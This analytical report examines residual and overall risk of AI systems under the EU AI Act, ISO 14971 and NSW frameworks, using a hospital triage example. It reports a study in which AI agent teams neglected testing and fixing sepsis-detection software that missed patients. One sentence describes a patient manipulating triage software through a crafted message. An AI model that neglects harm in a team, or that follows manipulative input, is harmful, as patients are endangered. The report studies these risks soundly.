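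Gasiola and colleagues argue that under the Act, severity comes first and probability matters only once the possible harm is serious enough. They cite the ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, which applies, with exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in a given case. Their argument explains how lawmakers sorted systems into risk levels better than it explains how a provider should judge residual risk under Article 9.

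Proportionality still requires estimates, since nobody can tell whether the software is suitable without measuring its errors. It has no numerical limit, and two reasonable judges could disagree about the balance. An organisation that wants a particular answer can exploit that freedom, much as it can exploit the choice of a disproportion factor.

### Testing the positions on the hospital's figures

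Someone who looks only at totals would approve the software, because it causes 10 wrong rankings instead of 20. But interpreter patients do worse with it, so anyone who refuses to trade one group's safety for another's would reject it. Rejecting it would spare interpreter patients one serious harm every ten years but lead to about 21 more serious harms to other patients over the same period. If the hospital has only these two options, rejection is very hard to defend.

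But it has other options. It could keep the software for most patients and have nurses alone rank those who need an interpreter. Or it could use the software for everyone and add the second clinical review only for patients who need an interpreter.

| Arrangement | Wrong rankings, interpreter patients | Wrong rankings, others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Software with nurse check for everyone | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
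| Same, but nurses alone for interpreter patients | 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Software with nurse check, plus second review for interpreter patients | 1.25 | 7.5 | 8.75 |

Both alternatives also produce a lower total than the original plan, so they are better by that plan's own standard. The original plan therefore fails the necessity step if the hospital can carry out one of the alternatives without creating new delays.

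A second review for all 50,000 patients costs €3 million and prevents one serious harm, which the hospital values at €2 million. If the cost is proportional to the number of patients, reviewing only the 5,000 in this group would cost €300,000. It would prevent 0.25 serious harms, worth €500,000, so it passes even a plain cost-benefit test. This assumes that the reviewer catches half of the remaining errors in this group too, which is doubtful if the reviewer works from the same poor translation as the nurse.

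With the review, interpreter patients face an error rate of 1 in 4,000, compared with 1 in 6,000 for others. Stopping use of the software until the rates are equal, as a strict egalitarian might want, would make both groups less safe. It makes more sense to continue using it and require the hospital to keep narrowing the gap, for instance by asking the provider to fix the software.

The positions would conflict more sharply if there were no alternative. Proportionality would probably still allow the software at 2.5 and 7.5 errors, since one group would lose little and the other would gain a lot. If interpreter patients instead suffered 8 of the 10 errors and everyone else 2, the total would be the same, but the hospital would have quadrupled the danger to a minority to protect the majority, which a court would be very unlikely to accept.

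### The assessment that deployers must make

*Article 27* of the European Union's AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement currently applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for most of the uses listed in Annex III. It also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to assess its triage software, as would a private hospital that provides emergency care as a public service. An ordinary private company that uses AI to choose job applicants would not, even though discrimination in hiring is a well-known problem.

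The hospital must describe how it will use the software, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them, and explain how human oversight will work. It must set out what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems on the market. If the facts change, it must update the information.

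Nothing in this list requires the hospital to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable or proportionate. It could report that the software fails patients who need an interpreter three times as often as others, describe its complaints procedure, notify the authority and start using the software without waiting for the authority to approve the assessment. The assessment is therefore better at revealing a problem than at preventing it, although equality law would still apply and the report could become useful evidence for a patient who sued.

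The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the July 2026 EU regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, left these questions unchanged. In Article 27, it amended only the paragraphs on data protection assessments and the official template. Deployers may now refer to an existing data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where it meets one of the article's duties. Under the old wording, the rights assessment had to "complement" the data protection one.

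Reusing a data protection assessment avoids duplicate work but could weaken the fundamental rights assessment. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports on advice from the Commission's research department, which found that data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights in practice. The hospital's data protection assessment might cover access to patient records thoroughly but not whether patients who need an interpreter wait longer. The hospital should copy the system description from it and write the part on discrimination from scratch.

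The larger change for Article 27 is its delay until December 2027. In *AI Omnibus*, ECNL, a European organisation that works on civil society law, criticises the delay for postponing protection against harmful systems.

The European Commission published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers will have to use the final version. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had called for public consultation on the template and for guidance on carrying out the assessments. The consultation and the explanatory notice accompanying the draft partly meet these requests. Because the template follows the structure of Article 27, it is unlikely to add a test of acceptability.

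### Scoring the effect on a right

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. When Prinzie asked other standards experts how to define an acceptable residual risk to rights, the only reply was a recommendation to combine disciplines and consult the people affected, with no method for setting a limit.

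Several methods rate the size of a risk. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) contains the research department's advice for applicants for EU research funding and is not official guidance. As Rijo describes it, each right receives its own rating of low, medium, high or very high, which combines the probability of the harm with its reach, its gravity and the difficulty of undoing it. The method uses no numerical score and does not average ratings across rights. Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free program that also rates four indicators for each right, as Rijo reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026).

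Rating each right separately would help the hospital's patients who need interpreters. The software improves the protection of health overall, so an average across rights could hide its effect on equal treatment. With a separate rating for non-discrimination, the hospital would have to consider that effect.

Article 27 covers all credit scoring, so lenders have a reason to develop their own assessment methods. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) combines a questionnaire with a matrix and tests this method on a lending system called LoanLens. For public authorities, ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases.

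According to Gasiola and colleagues, some legal scholars reject the idea of measuring a right's value. The harm may be intangible, such as the fear that someone will misuse leaked data, and it can look very different to the person who suffers it. Money is a poor measure of freedom of expression or democracy. When the Commission assessed the likely impact of the AI Act, it concluded that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

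Gasiola and colleagues reply that people can rank interferences without measuring them in a common unit, as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another. This is partly convincing. A hospital can say that a heart attack patient whose care is delayed is worse off than a patient whose address leaked. But a ranking does not show how far to reduce a risk, and a "medium" risk to equal treatment may still be unlawful. Four-level scales also share the weaknesses of other risk matrices. The second review would halve the error rate among interpreter patients, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000, but an assessor might rate both risks "low". The hospital should therefore record the error rates next to the ratings.

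### The rights annex of the draft standard

The draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to rights as well as to health and safety, and ETUC notes that it explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. CEN-CENELEC devotes an annex of about five pages to fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

The annex starts with who has a legal obligation to respect rights. This matters because the Charter mainly binds EU bodies and member states when they apply EU law, while a private company's duties usually come from other legislation. The annex then distinguishes the scope, strength and character of a right, and covers acceptability criteria for "interferences" and ways to assess their extent. These terms fit the proportionality approach better than simple multiplication does, since freedom from torture and the right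 to property differ greatly in how much interference they allow.

A provider that follows the annex still cannot determine for the hospital whether the extra errors are necessary. That depends on local alternatives the provider doesn't know about, such as how many nurses and interpreters are on duty at night.

The hospital's board could add two rules to its acceptability criteria. First, no group of patients may face a higher error rate than it would under nurses alone, even if other patients benefit. Second, if one group's error rate is higher than another's, the hospital must take any measure that would narrow the gap, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. With only a nurse check, the software breaks the first rule for interpreter patients, with 2.5 errors compared with 2 under nurses alone. Adding the second review for these patients reduces the figure to 1.25, which meets the rule.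 The software would still meet it as long as the reviewer caught at least a fifth of the errors that the nurse missed.

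## Adding up the risks that remain

A system can meet the acceptability criteria for every risk and still do too much harm in total. Suppose the hospital's software had 20 minor hazards, such as a slow alarm or a confusing screen, besides wrong rankings and faulty updates. The company accepted each minor hazard because each caused fewer than 0.1 serious harms a year. At 0.09 each, they would add 1.8 serious harms a year to the 2 from wrong rankings and the 0.6 expected from updates. The total would be 4.4, which is more than the 4 with nurses alone.

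The medical device standard ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to evaluate the overall residual risk after they have dealt with each risk separately. The British standards body BSI explains in a white paper on the standard that several small risks can combine into an unexpectedly big one. One sign of this is a large number of medium-level risks that the manufacturer cannot reduce any further. According to ISO guidance (2020), a cluster of borderline risks may likewise make the overall residual risk unacceptable.

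Rules for ignoring small risks make the problem harder to notice. According to *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007), such "de minimis" rules are widespread in US risk regulation. If the hospital ignored every risk below 0.1 serious harms a year, it would drop all 20 minor hazards from the list before anyone added them up.

ISO has no preferred method for judging the remaining risks as a whole and leaves the choice to the manufacturer. There are at least five methods, and they can produce different rankings of the same systems.

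### Taking the worst rating

The simplest method is to give the whole system the rating of its worst risk. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates AI agents on twelve dimensions, uses this method so that averaging cannot hide a high score. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also reports the highest risk level found in an assessment, along with a chart of how the risks are distributed.

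An average can hide a high-scoring risk. If nine risks score 1 and the tenth scores 5, the average is 1.4, which looks low. Using the worst rating as the overall rating avoids this, but it ignores how many risks there are. A system with twelve medium risks gets the same "medium" rating as a system with one, and the hospital's 20 minor hazards would not change its rating.

Some scores called "worst case" are still averages. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software that scores AI models for the EU's code of practice. In worst-case mode, the software takes a model's lowest safety score on each test item, then averages those scores across the items. If the lowest score were 100 on nine items and 0 on a tenth, the result would be 90.

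### Counting the risks above a line

The government of the Australian state of New South Wales published its *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* in 2022. Under the framework, a project team records the highest risk and the number of risks rated medium or higher for each of five principles: community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. The count distinguishes twelve medium risks from one, which the highest rating alone would not do.

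The count still leaves out low risks, so the 20 minor hazards would probably not appear. It also gives a medium risk the same weight as a very high one. An entry of "highest: very high, number: 5" could mean one very high risk and four medium ones, or five very high ones. And the number depends on how the team divides up its risks. It could count errors with patients who need an interpreter as one risk, or as one for each language.

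A team that cannot answer a question in the framework must treat the unknown as a midrange risk, begin with a pilot and watch closely for harm. This rule is good because a team could otherwise lower its count by not investigating. But an unknown risk may turn out to be much worse than midrange. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, is more cautious. It has assessors record either an upper bound on a residual risk or a statement that they cannot give one, and never counts a missing estimate as zero.

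### Summing the expected harm

NIST's definition of residual risk as a sum does not explain how to do the addition. ISO says that nobody can evaluate the overall residual risk of a medical device by adding all the individual risks numerically, for three reasons:

- The probabilities belong to different harms, with different severities.
- Some probabilities come from good data, others are expert guesses, and some are impossible to estimate. ISO's example of the last kind is the probability of a software failure.
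- The broad categories that most manufacturers use for severity cannot be combined. There is no answer to "moderate" plus "serious".

The hospital expects 2.6 serious harms a year, 2 from wrong rankings and 0.6 from faulty updates. This total avoids the first and third problems because it counts only serious harms to patients. It is lower than the 4 expected with nurses alone. Unlike a worst rating or a count, the total includes every estimated risk, however small.

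The second problem remains, because the 2 comes from a test with planted errors, while the 0.6 depends on the provider's untested estimate. If the yearly chance of a faulty update were 1 in 15 instead of 1 in 50, updates would cause an average of 2 serious harms a year, bringing the total to 4 and making the software no better than the nurses. Ten years without a faulty update would not rule this out, since even at a rate of 1 in 15, the chance of that happening is about one half.

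NIST also wants organisations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure. A list of these risks belongs next to the sum, because a reader who sees only "2.6" will assume it covers every risk.

### Bounding the chance of any harm

The chance that at least one harm occurs is never more than the sum of the harms' separate probabilities. An organisation that knows these probabilities can therefore calculate an upper limit on that chance, even if it doesn't know how the harms are related. With ten harms at 1% each, the chance is at most 10%. If the harms are independent, it is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If a shared cause makes them always occur together, it is 1%.

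The bound holds whether or not the harms are independent. It suits events that an organisation wants to avoid altogether, such as a leak of all its patient records. For a more exact figure, ISO suggests fault tree analysis, which traces a harm back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

The chance that at least one harm occurs does not reflect how severe the harms are or how many people they affect. The sum of the individual chances is an upper bound on this chance, but it becomes useless for long lists. With 200 harms at 1% each, the sum is 200%, and no probability can exceed 100% anyway.

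### Plotting frequency against the number harmed

Engineers who deal with floods and chemical plants often use an FN curve, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of the Dutch university's teaching material, explains in detail. For every number n, the curve shows the yearly probability of an accident that kills n or more people. A regulator can draw a limit line that the curve should stay below:

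probability of n or more deaths ≤ C ÷ n^α

C is the highest probability allowed for an accident with at least one death, and α determines how much stricter the limit becomes for larger accidents. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if α is 1 and 100 times rarer if α is 2. For industrial sites, the Netherlands uses an α of 2 and a C of 1 in 1,000 per year, so the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 or more people may be at most 1 in 100,000. Authorities that let a site exceed the limit have to give reasons.

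That line, like HSE's criterion for major accidents, is meant for industrial sites, but the hospital could draw its own line for serious harms. The curve would show the faulty update as a 2% chance of harming 30 people.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the board allows an accident that harms n or more patients a yearly probability of 30% divided by n. The limit for 30 patients is then 1%, so the faulty update fails at 2%, although it causes only 0.6 serious harms a year on average. Another system might have these accidents:

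| Patients harmed in the accident | Probability per year | Expected harms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 30 | 1% | 0.30 |

This system passes because its curve never exceeds the line, but it causes 0.94 serious harms a year. A curve that crosses the line at even one point fails, however far below it the rest of the curve is. Evans and Verlander would instead choose whatever minimises the average harm. The curve is still a good way to show a board what kinds of accident are possible, even if the board doesn't use a line to decide.

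### A steady 2.6 and an occasional 32

Two very different systems could both average 2.6 serious harms a year. The hospital's system causes about 2 in most years and about 32 in one year out of 50. A hypothetical steady system causes about 2.6 every year, with no risk of a large accident. Which system is rated better depends on the method. The figures below assume that ordinary triage errors occur independently.

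| Measure | Nurses alone | Steady system | Hospital's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected serious harms per year | 4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| Chance of 30 or more in a year | Almost zero | Almost zero | 2% |
| Average plus 3 standard deviations | 10 | 7.4 | 15.9 |

The two systems have the same expected harm. The hospital's system looks safer when judged by the chance of any harm in a year, because many of its harms fall in the same year, leaving more years free of harm. But anyone worried about large accidents would prefer the steady system.

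TU Delft says a Dutch advisory committee proposed the formula in the last row for judging risks to the whole country. The formula adds the average number of deaths a year to k times the standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies from year to year. The committee suggested setting k to 3. TU Delft's worked example understates the effect because it treats 100 deaths in one accident as 100 independent deaths.

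When applied to serious harms instead of deaths, the formula scores the hospital's system as worse than nurses alone. But over 50 years, nurses alone would cause about 200 serious harms and the software about 130, including the 30 from one faulty update. Rejecting the software for this reason would be very hard to justify, because the board would be accepting 70 more serious harms to avoid one accident that harms 30 people. The formula gives nurses alone the better score for any k above about 0.6, so a board that followed it would reject the software even if it only mildly disliked variation.

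There are still good reasons to treat 30 harms at once as worse than 30 separate ones. The hospital's staff could not give 30 extra patients the care they would give one, and people might stay away from the emergency department afterwards. But an injured patient is no worse off because 29 others were injured too. I would give the average the most weight when deciding between the software and the nurses, and use the 32 to decide how much to spend on preventing faulty updates.

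The hospital's experience would also be misleading. About 82% of ten-year periods would have no faulty update, so managers would usually see 2 serious harms a year and might conclude that the estimate of 2.6 was too high.

### Safe parts that combine badly

A simple sum assumes that each risk stays the same size when the others are present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents that behave well alone can behave much worse as a team. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents (one project manager and eight coders) running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

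With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 or less for the other two models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Testing the single agent would not have predicted how the team behaved, nor would testing the team on the other task.

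Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team tended to stay within their own part of the job, and were less likely to test the finished software on real data or fix it when they saw that it missed patients. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. This doesn't prove that those differences caused the gap, because the researchers observed the behaviours but did not control them. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

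Reviews of each agent's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification for the team with a safety lead who had the power to change any part of the software. A company that reviews each hazard separately can make a similar mistake if nobody is responsible for the total risk. ISO calls for people with the necessary knowledge, experience and authority to evaluate the overall residual risk, and recommends including some who know how the device works in practice.

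The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to triage. But the study casts doubt on the rule in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* that a group of agents takes the rating of its riskiest member. Under this rule, nine agents that would each be rated low-risk would also be rated low-risk as a group, however badly they worked together.

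A single agent's capabilities can also create risks in combination. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) counts such "combinatorial risks" among the common residual risks of AI agents. For example, a triage system might read messages from patients and also reorder the queue. Either ability could be harmless alone, but together they might let a patient move up the queue by writing a message that manipulates the software.

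Safeguards can also interfere with each other. ISO gives the example of X-ray staff who are told never to leave an unconscious patient unattended, but also to stand behind a protective screen while taking the image. The hospital could create a similar conflict by telling nurses to record their own ranking before looking at the software's, and also to respond immediately to its alarms. Too many warnings can also make nurses pay less attention to each one. If nurses then caught 70% of wrong rankings instead of 80%, these errors would cause 3 serious harms a year instead of 2, even if every warning had worked well when tested alone.

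BSI also mentions the danger of a single safeguard that controls two risks. Suppose the estimate of 30 people harmed by a faulty update already assumes that nurses catch 80% of the resulting errors. If the nurses were tired and caught only 60%, the number would double to 60, or 1.2 a year on average. Harm from ordinary wrong rankings would also double, from 2 to 4 people a year, so the yearly total would rise from 2.6 to 5.2.

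A sum can include interaction effects without showing where they come from. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, divides a system's risk into parts for its datasets, hardware and models, then adds them. Those parts include any interactions, though the method allows for separate interaction terms. A manager could therefore have the right total but misjudge what to fix. If some harm occurred only when a new model was used with old data, fixing either one would prevent it, but the manager would see two separate problems. ISO recommends testing safeguards in combination as well as individually. The hospital could do this by running a practice shift with planted errors, every warning switched on and the usual number of night staff.

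### Harms with no common unit

The hospital's sum works because it counts only one kind of harm. To include a leaked medical record or an unfair ranking, the hospital would have to decide how many of these equal one serious injury.

Any single score for unlike things depends on weights that someone has to choose. The software in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* makes this unusually visible. It combines a model's safety score, s, with a measure of its capability, c, and users set the weight, w, themselves:

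score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The same model, with a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60, gets 90 if w is 0, 60 if w is 0.5, and 40 if w is 1.

Sometimes a decision doesn't need exact weights. Suppose the software prevented 1.4 serious harms a year compared with nurses alone, but brought a 1% yearly chance of leaking all 50,000 patients' records, or 500 records a year on average. The board would only have to decide whether leaking about 360 records is worse than one serious harm. Most people would probably say it isn't, unless the records were extremely sensitive, and they wouldn't need to put a price on either.

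This approach doesn't suit harms that the law forbids trading off, such as unlawful discrimination. The hospital needs a separate limit for these. The NSW Government avoids part of the problem by tallying fairness and privacy separately and never combining its five principles into one score. But separate tallies can't show which of two projects is better if one is fairer and the other more private.

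### Several systems acting on one person

Under Article 9, a provider judges the overall residual risk of one system, but a patient may encounter several in a single visit. A hospital might use one system to rank patients, a second to read their scans and a third to allocate beds. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious error with a given patient, the patient's chance of experiencing at least one serious error would be up to 3 in 1,000. To bring that down to 1 in 1,000, each system's chance of a serious error would have to fall to about 1 in 3,000.

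The systems can also pass errors on. If the third system treats a low triage ranking as evidence that a patient can wait for a bed, a mistakenly low ranking delays the patient twice. Errors may also affect the same people each time. Patients who need an interpreter might face a slightly higher error rate with all three systems, and each provider might consider its own gap tolerable.

Three providers could each do their job properly without anyone noticing the combined effect of their systems. Only the hospital knows which systems its patients encounter, so it should keep a list of them and estimate the total risk for a typical urgent patient, and separately for groups likely to do worse.

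### Many organisations relying on one model

A risk that is acceptable to each buyer can be unacceptable when there are many buyers. TU Delft gives the example of a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical failure. A thousand such cars would cause an average of one death every hundred years, while 10 million equally safe cars would cause 100 deaths a year.

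AI systems that share software can all fail at once. Suppose 100 hospital groups like this one each have a 2% yearly chance of a faulty update that harms 30 people. The expected total is 60 people harmed a year, whether or not the groups share software. If each group had a different provider, about two groups would have a faulty update in an average year. If all of them used the same software and received the same updates, on average no one would be harmed in 49 years out of 50, and 3,000 people would be harmed in the other. Insurers have the same problem when one event causes losses for many customers.

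Each hospital's assessment would be the same in both cases, at 2% and 30 people. But the actual danger to its patients could be greater with shared software, because an affected hospital could not send patients to a neighbour with the same fault.

The Dutch limit for industrial sites depends heavily on the assumption that sites fail independently. TU Delft derives the limit by dividing a national allowance among 1,000 such sites. Good years at some sites partly offset bad years at others, so the standard deviation of the national total is only about 32 times that of one site (the square root of 1,000). If a single cause made all the sites fail together, the standard deviation would be 1,000 times that of one site. By the same reasoning, the limit for each site would then have to be 1,000 times stricter.

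Shared software can also concentrate harm on the same people. If three employers use hiring tools that each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and the tools make unrelated mistakes, all three will wrongly reject 1 qualified applicant in 1,000. If they instead share one tool with the same error rate, and it judges each applicant the same way every time, all three will wrongly reject 1 in 10. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so none would see the difference in its own figures.

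Different products may also share a weakness if they are built on the same general model, or on models that fail the same questions, as Kelly and colleagues found. The NSW Government asks project teams whether an AI system is a single point of failure for their service. The question is useful for one hospital, but the hospital can't tell from its answer how many others depend on the same system. The provider knows how many customers it has and should estimate the harm from a fault that reaches all of them. If several providers' products use the same general model, a regulator would have to make this estimate, because no provider can see the others' customers.

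### If every risk is acceptable, is the whole?

A company that has judged each risk acceptable can conclude that the system as a whole is acceptable only if several other things are also true.

The list of risks has to be complete. *R-BED* distinguishes harm caused by failures, by misuse and by a system that works exactly as intended. The last kind is easy to miss because a count of the system's errors would leave it out. The triage software could rank every patient correctly and still harm some of those at the bottom of the queue, if they waited so long that they went home untreated.

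The company must not count the same benefit against each risk separately. Suppose the software prevents the 4 serious harms a year that nurses cause when they work without it, and the company accepts any risk smaller than that benefit. Risks of 2, 0.6 and 1.5 serious harms a year would each pass, but together they would cause 4.1, more than the software prevents. ISO tells manufacturers to take all their separate benefit-risk analyses into account when they evaluate the overall residual risk. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 also requires them to weigh that overall risk against the benefits in a single step. According to BSI, the previous edition had two steps and left it unclear whether the benefits could count in the first.

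The limits for single risks also have to add up to an acceptable total. The company can ensure this by setting the total first and dividing it. If it would accept 2.5 serious harms a year, it might allow 1.7 for wrong rankings and 0.5 for faulty updates, and reserve 0.3 for risks it has not found. The hospital's 2 and 0.6 would both exceed these limits, so the company would discover the problem while judging the individual risks. The division is partly arbitrary, and it could make the company spend a lot on reducing one risk when reducing another would be cheaper. The company should therefore be free to move part of the allowance from one risk to another within the same total.

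Finally, the risks must not make each other worse, and the company must look beyond one system and one customer. Dividing up a total doesn't ensure either. A tired team of nurses could still double both of the hospital's risks, and an update could still reach 100 hospital groups on the same night.

If all these conditions hold, the company's argument is sound. The hospital's software fails the third condition, since its total of 2.6 is above the limit of 2.5. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, so a better test could reverse the result. But if the company had decided beforehand that the best estimate must meet the limit, it would have to treat the risk as too high until such a test showed otherwise.

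## Steps to take when the remaining risk is too high

The hospital's software has an expected 2.6 serious harms a year, just above the board's limit of 2.5. The board could add safeguards, restrict the software's use, stop using it, seek outside advice or ask the provider to change it. These steps protect patients to very different degrees, and some only change who makes the decision.

Suppose the hospital group has five equally busy sites. The table counts serious harms among all the group's emergency patients, including any whom nurses rank without the software.

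| Step | Expected serious harms per year | Evidence that should trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign that halves the software's errors | 1.6 | The errors have a cause the provider can fix |
| Second clinical review | 1.6 | Tests show that it catches errors nurses miss |
| Trying each update at one site first | 2.1 | One fault could reach every site at once |
| Nurses alone for patients who need an interpreter | 2.5 | A group does worse with the software than without it |
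| Pilot at one site | 3.7 | A pilot could answer an important open question |
| Outside review | No change until someone acts on it | The estimate is weak, or its author wants the launch |
| Consulting a regulator | No change until someone acts on it | A high risk remains that the hospital cannot reduce |
| Suspending use | 4 | There are signs of a sudden fault |
| Abandoning the software | 4 | No practicable change would make it better than the alternative |

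Exceeding the limit by 0.1 is a good reason to improve the system, but stopping its use for that reason alone would make patients less safe, because nurses working without it cause 4 serious harms a year.

### Redesign and extra safeguards

MIL-STD-882E (2012), the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The first choice is to remove the hazard through design. The second is to change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe, followed by built-in safety features and then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone where an accident could kill or badly injure someone. The hospital's main protection, the nurse check, is a procedure, so it belongs to this weakest group.

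A redesign makes sense when the provider knows what causes the errors. If half of the software's 50 errors a year came from missing blood pressure readings, the provider could stop the software from ranking patients who lack a reading. If the errors have no visible pattern, the hospital needs another safeguard now, because a better model promised for next year does little for current patients.

Trying updates at one site first would probably be the cheapest option. A faulty update would then harm 6 people instead of 30, so the expected harm from updates would fall from 0.6 to 0.12 people a year, and the total to about 2.1. This works only if staff notice the fault before the other sites install the update. Wrong rankings are easy to miss, so the first site should run a fixed set of test cases after every update. Trying updates this way would bring the hospital within its limit, but its ALARP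 rule would still require the second clinical review.

### Narrowing the use

Using software for fewer patients always reduces the harm it causes, but it can increase the total harm to patients. If the hospital used the software for a random half of its patients, the software would cause 1.3 serious harms a year instead of 2.6. Nurses working alone would cause 2 among the other half, bringing the total to 3.3.

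Narrowing the software's use therefore helps only if the excluded patients do better without it, as those who need an interpreter do. California followed similar logic when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways but not from streets. The hospital might also want to switch the software off on nights when too few nurses are on duty to check it. It should first find out how well nurses perform alone on those nights, since they would be just as short of time.

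### What a pilot can answer

A three-month pilot at one site would cover about 2,500 patients. At the expected rate of 1 wrong ranking in 5,000, the hospital would probably see none. By the rule of three, that result would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 830. The rate for nurses alone is 1 in 2,500, so a system worse than the nurses could easily pass the pilot.

The pilot would be much better for studying common events, such as how long each check takes and whether nurses ignore the alarms. It could also measure how often nurses catch planted errors. If the hospital mainly wants to know how often the software is wrong, it can run the software silently, ranking real patients without showing the results to anyone on duty. This puts nobody at risk, but it can't show how nurses would respond to the rankings.

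### Outside review in New South Wales

An outside review reduces the risk only if someone acts on the findings. New South Wales has twice changed its rules on when government agencies need such a review.

Under the NSW Government's 2022 framework, agencies rated their own systems. They had to get an outside review if any risk was still midrange or higher after safeguards, or if the project cost more than $5 million or used a particular state fund. Midrange was a fairly low threshold, and the framework's examples included public-facing chatbots and red light cameras. The reviewers' recommendations were not binding, but an agency that rejected one was supposed to record its reasons.

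From October 2024, only systems with high residual risk needed outside review, the technology news site InnovationAus reported. The risk had to be rated high or greater after the agency had applied all its safeguards, according to Australian Government Architecture, a federal guide to government technology policy.

The main argument for a higher threshold is that expert time is scarce, and reviewing a red light camera leaves a committee less time for riskier systems such as facial recognition. Laura Christie, the state's chief information and digital officer, told a NSW Legislative Council (2024) inquiry that assessing every use centrally would create a "considerable bottleneck" and do little to build agencies' own skills. Another official, Daniel Roelink, said the new version paired the higher threshold with additional controls, especially for generative AI.

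The main argument against it is that agencies were still rating their own risks. An agency that wanted to avoid review could now rate a serious risk "midrange". Abigail Boyd, a member of the inquiry, pointed out that the state's auditor had found self-assessment of cybersecurity unreliable. She also said police officials had told her they had not tested a facial recognition tool for racial bias. When she asked who checks agencies' assessments, Christie named the agencies' own audit and risk committees and the Auditor-General.

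Some evidence suggests that the reviewers found problems the agencies had missed. Brookes's *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* reports that the committee passed a dozen assessments in its first year, and that all of the projects needed changes first. But no public record shows what most of the changes were or whether they prevented any harm, and an advisory committee will usually find something to recommend. Officials at the inquiry could not name a project that the government had turned down on ethical grounds.

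Few systems seem to have received such scrutiny even under the lower threshold. In March 2024, the state's Ombudsman reported on more than 275 AI and automated decision tools and found "little evidence of any external or independent assessment", according to iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*. Some of these tools were probably simple or older than the framework, so it is unclear how many should have been reviewed. Still, lowering the threshold again would achieve little if agencies did not apply it.

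### From residual to inherent risk

Since the state's next redesign, agencies answer 16 questions and built-in scoring now sets the risk level. Digital NSW, which runs the framework, describes this as a rating of the system before mitigations. The new assessment takes about 15 minutes, while the old one took more than 40 hours. High-risk and critical-risk systems must go to the review committee. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that the state's August 2026 AI policy also includes this requirement.

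This is a better trigger than residual risk, because an agency can no longer avoid review by exaggerating how well its safeguards work. The hospital's software would almost certainly qualify, since the framework treats uses that inherently involve health or safety as high-risk by default. Someone outside the hospital would then ask about the nurse check, and the hospital could not use its own 80% figure to show that no review was necessary. According to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, the public chatbot that counted as midrange in 2022 now counts as high-risk. The redesign has therefore probably brought back some of the reviews that the 2024 change removed.

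The disadvantage is that well-protected systems will also take up the committee's time. Agencies can still answer the 16 questions incorrectly. CSIRO, the national science agency, helped with the redesign. Its *Building trust in government AI* reports tests on more than 2,400 use cases. Only 20 of these were reference cases for checking that the scoring gave the right risk level, so the tests are better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

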